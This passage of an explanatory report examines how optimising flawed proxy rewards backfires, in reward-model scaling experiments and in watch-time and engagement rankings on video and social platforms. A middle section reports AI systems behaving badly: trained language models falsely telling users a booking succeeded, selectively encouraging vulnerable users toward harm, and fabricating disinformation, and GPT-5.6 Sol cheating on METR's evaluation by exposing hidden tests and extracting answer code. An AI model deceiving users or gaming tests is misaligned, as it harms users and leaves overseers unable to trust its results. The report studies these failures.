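With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The original policy scores 0. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains fade. The table uses the best-of-n formula with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

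| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

Choosing from 100 answers gives a better result than choosing from ten, but choosing from a million gives a worse result than either. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at a distance of d = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

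Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then checked its predictions for up to 60,000. This check makes the formula more convincing than one fitted only to results already seen.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold scores took longer to fall. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A penalty on KL divergence did no more than stopping training early would, since the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

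The language model's size made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger agents exploit flawed rewards more, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model. Perhaps the smallest networks in the traffic simulation couldn't represent the harmful policy at all, while both language models could already write almost any answer.

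They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of regularly retraining the proxy on fresh judgements. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, the predicted gold score rises by βd log k. They did not test this prediction. Retraining would be relevant to video feeds because companies collect new viewing data all the time. New data on completions would correct the proxy's predictions, but completions would still be the goal.

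These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall than for any exact formula. Less capable models relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that correcting a video reward for duration alone may not repair it.

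Researchers have not yet settled how the curve depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the work of Gao and colleagues the closest earlier experiment to its own, and notes that they found no explicit law for dataset size.

The gold model only imitates human judgement. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. A similar experiment on a video feed would measure errors in predicting who will finish a video, but not the difference between finishing a video and valuing it.

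### Language models trained for approval

Two later studies used rewards closer to engagement. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already received safety training. In each round, it talked to the simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones.

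In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use and gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them, and the model learned to give such replies. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training, and other models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly.

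The researchers then made the second setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that looked at average behaviour would probably miss this, because 98% of conversations would look fine. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

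Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model then stopped falsely claiming success but learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

All these users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward bad advice, so the study doesn't show how many real people would reward it. That number matters less given the 2% result, which suggests that a small minority is enough if the model can tell who they are. OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o is the closest case with real users.

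El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over audiences with sales pitches, election statements and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote competing messages. Another language model played 20 people with different biographies, each of whom chose between the messages. The researchers trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

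The paper's most striking result is that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose 188.6% while engagement rose 7.5%. The 7.5% gain means the trained model's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, where equal appeal would give 50%. The share of posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. Llama's posts also became more popular after training, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

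El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, income and similar details. The table shows the social media results for the method that used comments.

| Model | Audience | Wins against the untrained model | Change in disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Biographies | 57.5% | +189% |
| Llama | Biographies | 52.4% | −29% |
| Qwen | Demographic details | 55.7% | +77% |
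| Llama | Demographic details | 55.8% | −3% |

Training for an audience made posts more popular in all four cases, but increased disinformation only for Qwen. Populist language in election statements and false claims about products rose more consistently, with average increases for both audiences.

Even these effects may have more than one cause. With the biographical audience, Qwen's sales pitches won barely more often after training, yet the share containing false claims rose from 0.91% to between 1.27% and 1.43%. Further training of any kind may have caused some of that rise, whatever the audience liked. Training a model on randomly chosen pitches would help to separate the effect of further training from that of the audience's preferences.

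Another language model counted the errors, and it treated small and large ones alike. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post said 80, which is false but much less serious than inventing an attack.

El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated audience's 55.9%, so the gain in appeal seems real for that task. They didn't run this check on social media posts. Real readers may know something about the news and reject a false report, which could weaken the incentive to make things up.

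### When a test score depends on cheating

These studies used fairly small models in settings that researchers had built to study flawed rewards. In June 2026, a much more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, interfered with an ordinary evaluation by exploiting its scoring rules. METR, which evaluates AI systems, was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

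METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

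| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and made-up research results in its documentation.

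METR's test shows that the model exploits scoring rules, but doesn't show how this behavior arose. Training on automatically scored tasks is a plausible cause. METR says the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was open enough to detect. If later models appear to cheat less, they may have improved or may have learned to avoid detection. Williams and colleagues saw a small example of the latter when filtering replaced false booking claims with subtle discouragement.

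### How a video feed differs from these settings

A recommender chooses among videos that other people have made, so it can't invent a death toll or pretend to have booked a ticket. The models that El and Zou trained are more like creators, who can make things up and can see which of their videos do well. The finding about the vulnerable 2% applies more directly to recommenders. The model could identify those users from a short description, and a recommender may have months of viewing history on each person.

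The size of the effects doesn't carry over to real platforms, because the researchers wrote the rules that linked each agent's behaviour to its reward. A platform's viewers might respond much more or much less strongly.

The studies of approval also provide little evidence about slow changes in taste. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but training was unstable, and harmful behaviour was not much more common than with one or two steps. They suspect their training method was too weak, so the result doesn't show that long-term optimisation is safe.

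A platform could run its own version of Gao and colleagues' experiment by training several recommenders, each putting a different weight on completed views, assigning each to a random group of viewers, and asking a sample from each group how they felt about the time they spent. If the ratings rose and then fell as the weight increased, the platform would know roughly how much weight to use. The ratings would replace the gold model, so the test would miss anything viewers can't judge, such as whether a video was true. A test of a few weeks would also end before creators had time to change what they make.

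## What platform data show about video length

In video companies' records of billions of real views, as in the worked example, watch time favours long videos and completion favours short ones. Researchers use the term "duration bias" for the part of a viewing measure that reflects a video's length rather than the viewer's interest. Most of the evidence comes from papers that propose a correction for this bias.

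### Opposite biases in the same records

Zheng and colleagues found both biases on WeChat Channels, the short-video service inside the Chinese app WeChat. The same views can produce both. If people watch an average of 15 seconds of a 20-second video and 24 seconds of a 60-second one, the longer video has more watch time, but the shorter one has a higher percentage watched, at 75% compared with 40%.

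Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, found that watch time also rose with video length in more than 20 billion samples from Kuaishou. Over 11 months, the app's recommendations shifted towards longer videos. The researchers attribute this shift to a feedback loop in which a system that maximises watch time shows more long videos, so more of its training data comes from long videos, and the next version favours them further. This is plausible, but creators may also have uploaded longer videos during those months, or viewers may have come to prefer them. The paper leaves out the actual counts for confidentiality, so outsiders can't tell how large the shift was.

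A test on the WeChat data shows how much of a watch-time score can come from video length alone. Zheng and colleagues trained seven recommendation models to predict watch time, then added up the actual watch time of the videos each model ranked highest. They also calculated this total for videos picked at random and for the longest videos.

| How the videos were picked | Total watch time |
|---|---|
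| At random | 117.4 |
| Longest first | 202.9 |
| Five of the trained models | 204.7 to 206.1 |
| AFN, another trained model | 201.6 |
| AFM, another trained model | 158.5 |

The best model beat the longest-first rule, which uses no information about the viewer, by only 1.6%. The trained models learned something about viewers' tastes, since 3% to 4.5% fewer of their picks were videos that people had abandoned within two seconds. But when one of them, LibFM, ranked videos by predicted watch time, more than half of its recommendations were exactly 60 seconds long, the maximum in the data, and fewer than 1.5% were shorter than 20 seconds.

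Both studies date from 2022 and describe systems that have since changed. Kuaishou, for example, adopted the correction that Zhan and colleagues proposed. The problem remains, and Chang and colleagues at Google cited both directions of bias as reasons for a new ranking model on YouTube Shorts in September 2026.

### How long the viewer wanted to watch

A viewer can't watch more of a video than there is, unless it repeats. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, build their explanation of duration bias on this fact. They suppose that each viewer has a desired watch time for a video, meaning how long they would watch if it were long enough. The log then records whichever is smaller:

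observed watch time = min(desired watch time, length of the video)

Finishing a short video is weaker evidence of interest than finishing a long one, because people with only mild interest also finish short videos. For example, if one viewer would watch 40 seconds of cooking and another would watch 200, both would finish a 30-second recipe, and the log would record 30 seconds for each. For a ten-minute recipe, it would record 40 seconds and 200 seconds.

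Zhao and colleagues support this with data from Kuaishou and WeChat. Among completed views, longer videos had a higher proportion of likes and forwards. The paper shows this only in a chart. Their explanation predicts this pattern, though longer videos also give people more time to like or forward them.

Two other patterns are weaker evidence that short videos end before some viewers want to stop. People replayed short videos more often than long ones, which could mean they wanted to keep watching, but automatic replay would produce the same pattern. Most viewers of 30-second videos either skipped them or watched them to the end, as would happen if desired watch times followed a bell curve cut off at 0 and 30 seconds.

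To turn desired watch time into a measure of interest, Zhao and colleagues assume that each further second is worth a little less to the viewer than the one before, while the cost in time and attention stays constant. The viewer stops when the next second is worth no more than it costs, which in their formula gives:

desired watch time = ω/c − 1

Here ω is the value per second at the start of the video, which depends on the viewer's interest, and c is the cost per second. If c is 0.05, a viewer with an ω of 3 wants 59 seconds and a viewer with an ω of 6 wants 119 seconds.

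The recommender has to learn how long viewers want to watch from logs that stop at the end of each video. When a viewer leaves early, training moves the model's estimate towards the interest implied by the observed watch time. When a viewer finishes, training mainly penalises estimates that imply the viewer would have left early. Medical statisticians use a similar method for patients who are still alive when a study ends, since they know only that each survived at least that long. To estimate how much longer a viewer who finished would have wanted to watch, the model has to rely on similar views of longer videos.

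The model's weak point is its assumption that desired watch time doesn't depend on the video's length. A viewer who likes a ten-second joke wouldn't want it to last two minutes, and the joke may be good because it is short. The model also assumes that people stop watching when it is best for them to stop, which the conflicted viewer described earlier often doesn't do. In the four-video example, the average desired watch time is 100 seconds for both the joke and the explainer, so the length bias between them disappears. The average for the sensational clip is 333 seconds, so it still scores higher than the explainer.

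### Comparing views of similar length

Watch Time Gain, the score described earlier, instead compares each view with views of videos of about the same length, without considering viewers' desires. When Zheng and colleagues trained LibFM to predict this score instead of watch time, 60-second videos fell from 52.3% of its recommendations to 18.5%, and videos under 20 seconds rose to about 8.6%. At any given length, people had also watched the new version's recommendations for longer than the old version's, so the change wasn't only in video length.

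Zheng and colleagues removed length from the model's inputs, but a model can still infer a video's length from features such as its category. They therefore added a second model that predicts length from the first model's scores, and trained the first model to make those predictions inaccurate.

Zhan and colleagues use ranks instead of averages. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the views by video length and divide them into groups of equal size.
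2. Replace each watch time with its quantile, the share of views in the group that lasted no longer. A view that outlasted 70% of its group gets 0.7.
3. Train one model on all the groups to predict this quantile.
4. Convert the prediction back into seconds, using the watch times recorded for that group.

The method worked best with about 30 groups, because with many more, each group had too few views to estimate the quantiles well.

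The fourth step limits how much this method can help short videos. A quantile of 0.7 might mean 10 seconds for a short clip and 400 for a documentary, and Kuaishou ranked videos by the seconds, which favours the documentary. Zhan and colleagues keep this effect deliberately because the company's goal was watch time. They wanted to stop long videos from distorting the predictions without changing that goal.

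Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Watch-time Feedback for Short-Video Recommendations*, train on a similar rank within each length group. They add yes-or-no labels, such as whether a view lasted longer than the median for videos of that length, for that video, or for that user. Using the video's own median keeps views of an unpopular video from always failing, and using the user's own median does the same for views by someone who rarely watches anything for long.

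### Finished views that tie

Ranking a video's viewers by watch time cannot distinguish between those who finish it without replaying it, because they all have the same watch time. Finished views are common. Zhao and colleagues report them in 17.5% of records in their Kuaishou data and 45.5% in their WeChat data. They criticise existing corrections for treating all finished views as equally strong evidence of interest.

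The objection applies to some corrections more than others, as the joke and the explainer from the worked example show. Viewers leave both videos at the same rate of 1% a second, so a measure free of length bias should give both the same average. In the table, a view's quantile is the share of the same video's views that lasted no longer.

| Measure | Finished joke (10 s) | Finished explainer (60 s) | Average joke view | Average explainer view |
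|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Quantile | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Watch Time Gain | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Desired watch time | At least 10 s | At least 60 s | 100 s | 100 s |

The quantile compares views only with others of the same length, but it still favours the joke because about 90% of the joke's viewers tie for first place and all get the top score. A company can fix this by giving tied views the average of the ranks they share. Each video's average score then becomes 0.5, and finishing the joke earns 0.55, compared with 0.73 for finishing the explainer. The objection applies less strongly to Watch Time Gain, which already gives little credit for finishing a video that nearly everyone finishes.

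None of these scores differ between a mildly interested viewer who finishes the 30-second recipe and a keen one. Zhao and colleagues prove that no formula can recover interest from observed watch time alone, because viewers with different levels of interest can all finish a video.

### Comparing views of the same video

Watch time depends on a video's subject and popularity as well as its length, and some people watch everything for longer than others do. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), a paper from TikTok's original owner ByteDance, deals with many of these factors at once by finding the quantile of each view's watch time within two groups: all views of the same video, and the same person's views of videos of similar length.

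They then combine the two quantiles. Suppose a view lasts longer than 80% of the other views of that video and 60% of the viewer's other views. On a bell curve, these quantiles are 0.84 and 0.25 standard deviations above the mean. Adding them and dividing by the square root of 2 gives 0.77, or a combined quantile of 0.78.

Comparing views within one video removes more than any correction for length does. If tied views share a rank, every video has the same average quantile among its own viewers, so the sensational clip loses its whole advantage over the explainer, but every good video also loses its advantage over every bad one. The quantile shows who enjoys a video more than its other viewers do, but contains no information about which video is better. Comparing each view with the viewer's own history restores that information, because people watch some videos for longer than others, but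 it also restores part of the sensational clip's advantage.

Liu and colleagues say their quantiles average one half for every video. This is exactly true only when no two views of a video are the same length, because they define a view's quantile as the share of views that lasted no longer than it did, as in the table above. The method may therefore keep some bias towards videos that most people finish.

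### A model that predicts the effect of length first

The YouTube Shorts model of Chang and colleagues splits each prediction into two parts. A baseline predicts each reaction, such as finishing the video, liking it or pressing dislike, using only the video's length, the context of the session and the viewer's general habits. The rest of the model uses all the inputs, including how the video relates to the viewer's interests, and learns to account for what the baseline missed. Training updates the two parts separately so that the baseline continues to explain as much as it can.

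The two parts add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. An invented example shows why this helps long videos.

| Video | Chance of completion from the baseline | Chance from the whole model | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short clip | 85% | 90% | 0.46 |
| Documentary | 10% | 30% | 1.35 |

The viewer is three times as likely to finish the clip as the documentary, but is much more likely to finish the documentary than its length would suggest.

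Besides the separate measures of consumption and of good or bad reactions described earlier, the model estimates how actively people respond. The ranking score leaves out this estimate because a tendency to press buttons doesn't show whether someone liked the video.

In a 14-day A/B test by Chang and colleagues, the new model raised the primary "viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67% over the existing model, without significant harm to the other measures that YouTube monitors. The paper doesn't define that metric. It might reflect survey answers or be another combination of clicks and seconds, and the result would mean quite different things in the two cases. The new model also changed how the system used likes, dislikes and survey answers, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting for length.

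On recorded data, the new model predicted likes better than the old one but completions slightly worse. It scored 0.672 for completions, compared with the old model's 0.690, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Chang and colleagues argue that the old model's score was inflated because it relied on people finishing short videos more often. Their breakdown by length supports this. The score rose by an average of 0.003 for videos over 60 seconds and fell by 0.005 for shorter ones. Both changes are much smaller than the overall drop of 0.018, most of which probably comes from comparisons between short and long videos, where length is the easiest clue.

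### Tests that use watch time as the answer key

Many of the other comparisons between methods have a built-in preference for longer watch time. A common test takes pairs of views and measures how often a method ranks the view with the longer watch time first, where guessing would score 0.5. Suppose someone finishes a 10-second joke and watches 240 seconds of a ten-minute documentary. A method that ranks by completion ratio puts the joke first, because its ratio is 1.0 and the documentary's is 0.4, and this counts as an error on the test.

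In tests by Liu and colleagues on a public Kuaishou dataset, ranking by completion ratio scored about 0.57 across all pairs of views, while most other methods scored between 0.67 and 0.72. When they compared only views of the same video, completion ratio scored about 0.675, similar to the other corrections. Within a single video, completion ratio and watch time rank views in the same order. Zhao and colleagues converted predicted ratios back into seconds before testing them on Kuaishou data. With one underlying model, completion ratio then scored 0.697, slightly better than the 0.683 from predicting watch time directly.

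Zhang and colleagues also replaced their rank label with the playing rate, their name for the completion ratio, and accuracy fell. But they measured accuracy in predicting watch time, so the result is weak evidence against treating completion as a sign of interest.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well each method finds videos that interest people, but they also had to define interest from watch time. They counted a viewer as interested if the view lasted longer than 70% of all views, or if the viewer finished a video shorter than that threshold. Someone who finishes a five-second clip therefore counts as interested, although the paper's main argument is that such a view is very weak evidence of interest. Their method's advantage also depends on the recommendation model used with it. On WeChat data, it scored 0.703 against 0.602 for Watch Time Gain with one model, but 0.707 against 0.703 with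 another.

### What the live tests measured

Live tests avoid this bias when they measure users' total watch time, because a minute of comedy then counts as much as a minute of documentary.

| Live test | Change in total or average watch time | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 24 hours on Kuaishou | +0.75% | No significant change in likes, follows, shares or comments |
| Zhang and colleagues, five days in two Kuaishou feeds | +1.05% and +1.08% | App usage +0.33% and +0.41% |
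| Zhao and colleagues, one week on a commercial platform | +2.9% | Click-through rate +0.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, a large short-video platform | +0.32% | Finished videos +1.1%, skip rate −0.9% |

These gains are small but probably real. Zhan and colleagues tested each version on more than 15 million users, and say that a typical improvement to Kuaishou's system increases watch time by about 0.1%. The percentages aren't comparable because each test had a different starting point.

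Only Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of grouping by length. Without length groups, their rank label raised watch time by 0.69% and 0.65% in the two feeds. With length groups, the increases were 1.05% and 1.08%, about 0.4 percentage points higher. Adding the yes-or-no labels brought the total increase to more than 2% in both feeds.

The test by Zhang and colleagues also gives a rough check on the earlier Kuaishou result. Zhan and colleagues found that their method beat an older YouTube technique, which gives longer views more weight in training, by 0.56 points. In the later test, their method again did better, but by 0.27 to 0.36 points, about half as much.

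Both of those papers come from Kuaishou, and most of the people who ran the live tests work for the companies whose systems they tested. Only they have access to such data, but they also have reasons to publish successes, and outsiders can't repeat the tests.

### Completed views as the only reward

Few studies isolate the effect of rewarding completed views. Kuaishou's system, for instance, predicts complete viewing alongside several other behaviours, so its results don't show the effect of rewarding completion alone. The expectation that such a reward would fill a feed with short clips rests mainly on the finding that people watch a smaller percentage of longer videos, and on the arithmetic of the worked example.

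*Short-Form Video Recommendations with Multimodal Embeddings* (2025) describes the closest example from a live platform. The developers tested a conventional recommendation model on real users and found a strong bias towards short videos. Engagement rose only modestly, and they decided not to deploy the model. The replacement used CLIP, which relates images to text, to represent what each video shows. The bias towards short videos fell significantly, and the number of videos that people watched at least halfway rose by 50% (confidence interval 22% to 78%).

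That test compared two ways of representing videos, so it doesn't show that a completion reward caused the original bias. The conventional model also concentrated heavily on popular videos, and the replacement reduced both problems, so part of the bias may have come from how the model represented videos. The developers' measure of success is also biased by length, since watching half of a 10-second clip takes five seconds, while half of a 10-minute documentary takes five minutes.

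## What experiments and audits show about sensational content

In the worked example, the frozen-lake clip beat an explainer of the same length because of an assumption that people find it hard to leave a video that holds back its ending. Sensational content holds attention through shock, outrage, fear or a withheld outcome, out of proportion to what it tells the viewer. Critics make three separate claims about it: that it attracts clicks, that it keeps people watching to the end, and that ranking systems show people more of it than they want.

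The evidence is strongest for clicks, because one website ran thousands of randomised trials of its headlines. Audits of Twitter, now X, support the claim about ranking for political posts, but not for posts in general. The claim about watching to the end matters most for a completed-view reward, but the trials and audits support it only indirectly, because none of them reports how many people finished a video.

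### Headlines and clicks

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012, was a pioneer of clickbait. For each story, its editors wrote several headlines, showed each visitor one at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, in which visitors saw 53,699 headlines a total of 205 million times. All the headlines in a trial belonged to the same story, so the story can't explain why one headline got more clicks than another.

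The researchers counted negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive words, such as "love" and "beautiful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to a low average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise the rate to about 1.42%. That is one extra click for every 3,100 showings, or about 65,000 extra clicks over 205 million showings.

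Other features of a headline can matter far more than whether it contains a negative word. In one trial, all four headlines contained a negative word, yet the best had a click-through rate of 1.10% and the worst 0.66%.

Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would all attract clicks, but only sadness did. Fear reduced clicks, and the result for anger was inconclusive. In a further analysis of many emotions, which the researchers had not planned in advance, combinations such as outrage were associated with more clicks. The trials therefore show that negative headlines attract clicks, but not that shocking or frightening ones do.

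Earlier studies had linked fear and anger to sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private on what they want to read, but share in public partly to show others their views. A reward for shares might therefore favour angrier material than a reward for clicks. The researchers also found that Upworthy's later headlines got fewer clicks than its early ones, perhaps because readers had tired of the style.

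### From the click to the last second

A title that attracts more clicks can still lead to fewer completed views if the video disappoints viewers. The invented figures below are for 1,000 people who see a video's title.

| Title and video | Clicks | Share of clickers who finish | Completed views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain title, decent video | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Misleading title, dull video | 100 | 25% | 25 |
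| Suspenseful title, outcome at the end | 100 | 80% | 80 |

A reward for clicks ranks the misleading and suspenseful videos equally, and both above the plain one. A reward for completed views improves on this by ranking the misleading video last. YouTube moved away from counting views because people were clicking on videos and then abandoning them. But rewarding completed views also puts the suspenseful video even further ahead of the plain one. Changing the reward from clicks to completions would therefore remove one kind of sensational content and encourage another.

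This assumes that suspense keeps people watching. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of research on how the media and social psychology portray human nature, notes that viewers in many countries have stronger physical reactions to negative news than to positive news, and says this helps explain why negative news holds attention. But a viewer who reacts strongly to a gruesome clip may also swipe it away, just as Upworthy's readers clicked less on headlines with fear-related words.

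A platform could test the assumption directly by randomly showing each viewer one of two versions of the same 60-second video, one that reveals the outcome at the start and one that reveals it at the end. If the difference were as large as in the worked example, where 55% of viewers finish the explainer and 84% finish the sensational clip, about 40 viewers per version would usually be enough to detect it. If suspense raised completions by only 2.3%, the same increase that a negative word produces in clicks, the test would need about 24,000 viewers per version, which is still a small number for a large platform. The platform could also ask these viewers whether they were glad they had watched, to judge whether the extra completions were worthwhile.

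### What Twitter's ranking added

People who click on sensational material and finish it might want to see it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter's ranking at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Comparing the two feeds let them tell whether a user saw angry tweets because of the ranking or because the user followed angry people.

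Participants rated tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. The table shows how much higher or lower the ranked feed scored than the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

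If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed. The ranked feed's political tweets were also more hostile to the other side, and people felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from that feed.

People wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, although Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept users on the site longer. The model of a viewer with impulsive and reflective sides would predict this. For tweets of all kinds, however, people slightly preferred the ranked feed, and it made them feel a little happier. The audit therefore supports the claim that ranking shows people more than they want of one kind of sensational content, angry political posts, but it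 doesn't show that the ranked feed as a whole was worse for them.

Milli and colleagues also worked out what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by people's answers. From the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated, they chose the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

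The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured only one moment. It may also understate the effect of ranking, because people who have learned what gets attention on Twitter write angrier tweets, which then also appear in the chronological feed. According to Milli and colleagues, a different team's audit, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, also found that the ranked feed showed more emotional content than the chronological feed.

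### Which reactions the ranking counts

A later audit suggests that replies may be part of the reason. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users of X about their values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts the ranking promoted from those accounts tended to express values the user ranked lower, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

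People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, perhaps because they often replied to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions the researchers recorded, but X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum weight, if every other reaction counted the same as a like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score, and a feed trained on that score would show people more of what they argue with.

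This explanation is still tentative. The researchers recorded 961 reactions from 149 people, but only about 65 of these were replies, and they say other studies need to test whether replies cause the mismatch. A post can also clash with a reader's values without being sensational.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a small news site to study the feedback between readers and ranking. Each participant saw ten articles about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum, clicked on one and said whether they would like or share it. In a first experiment with 432 people, the articles were in random order. Participants with strong political views said they would like or share about half of the articles they clicked on, compared with 30% to 40% for everyone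 else. The likelihood of a click rose by a factor of 1.09 for each place higher in the list, so people were about 2.2 times as likely to click on the first article as the tenth.

These habits are enough to change a ranking. Suppose 100 people with strong views click on one article and 100 centrists click on another. If the site counts only clicks, at one point each, the articles tie. If it adds 100 points for each like or share, and 50% of the first group and 35% of the second react, the scores are 5,100 and 3,600. The first article moves up the list, where readers with more moderate views are more likely to click on it.

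In a second experiment, with 1,534 participants, the ranking changed as people used it. One version counted only clicks and gave everyone the same list. The other added 100 points for a like or share and kept separate lists for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers. Left- and right-leaning readers who used the second version clicked about 20% more often on articles from the extreme outlets on their own side, and 15% to 20% less often on centrist articles, than those who used the first. Centrist readers' choices hardly changed.

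The experiment changed the reward and the personalisation together, so it can't show how much each contributed. In simulations based on the first experiment, personalisation had the larger effect. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the number of participants suggests, because each person's clicks affected what later people saw. There were only three independent runs for each topic and version, too few for a significance test that compares whole runs. The study shows how a small group's reactions can shape everyone's ranking, but not that the result is more sensational, because an article from an extreme outlet can be soberly written.

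### Shallow recommendations or a shallow catalogue

In *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present SCOPE-Bench, a test of whether recommenders favour shallow content. A language model scored about 150,000 videos for depth on a scale from 0 to 6. A video scores 0 if it mainly offers feeling, humour or spectacle, 3 if it shows how to do something, and 6 if it builds a general principle. The model gave the same score as human judges 78% of the time.

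The researchers trained 13 recommenders on about a million recorded interactions from 10,000 users. They compared the average depth of each recommender's top 20 videos with that of videos picked at random. They reported depth as a percentage of the maximum score.

| How the videos were picked | Full dataset | Smaller sample |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.59 | 6.90 |
| Shallowest of the 13 recommenders | 6.70 | 6.22 |
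| Deepest of the 13 recommenders | 7.59 | 8.12 |

Deng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that recommenders consistently prefer shallow videos. On the full dataset, all 13 recommenders chose slightly deeper videos than random picking did, and on the smaller sample only four chose shallower ones. The recommended lists are shallow because nearly everything in the catalogue is. On the depth scale from 0 to 6, the average video in the full dataset scores about 0.4, and the best recommender's picks average about 0.46.

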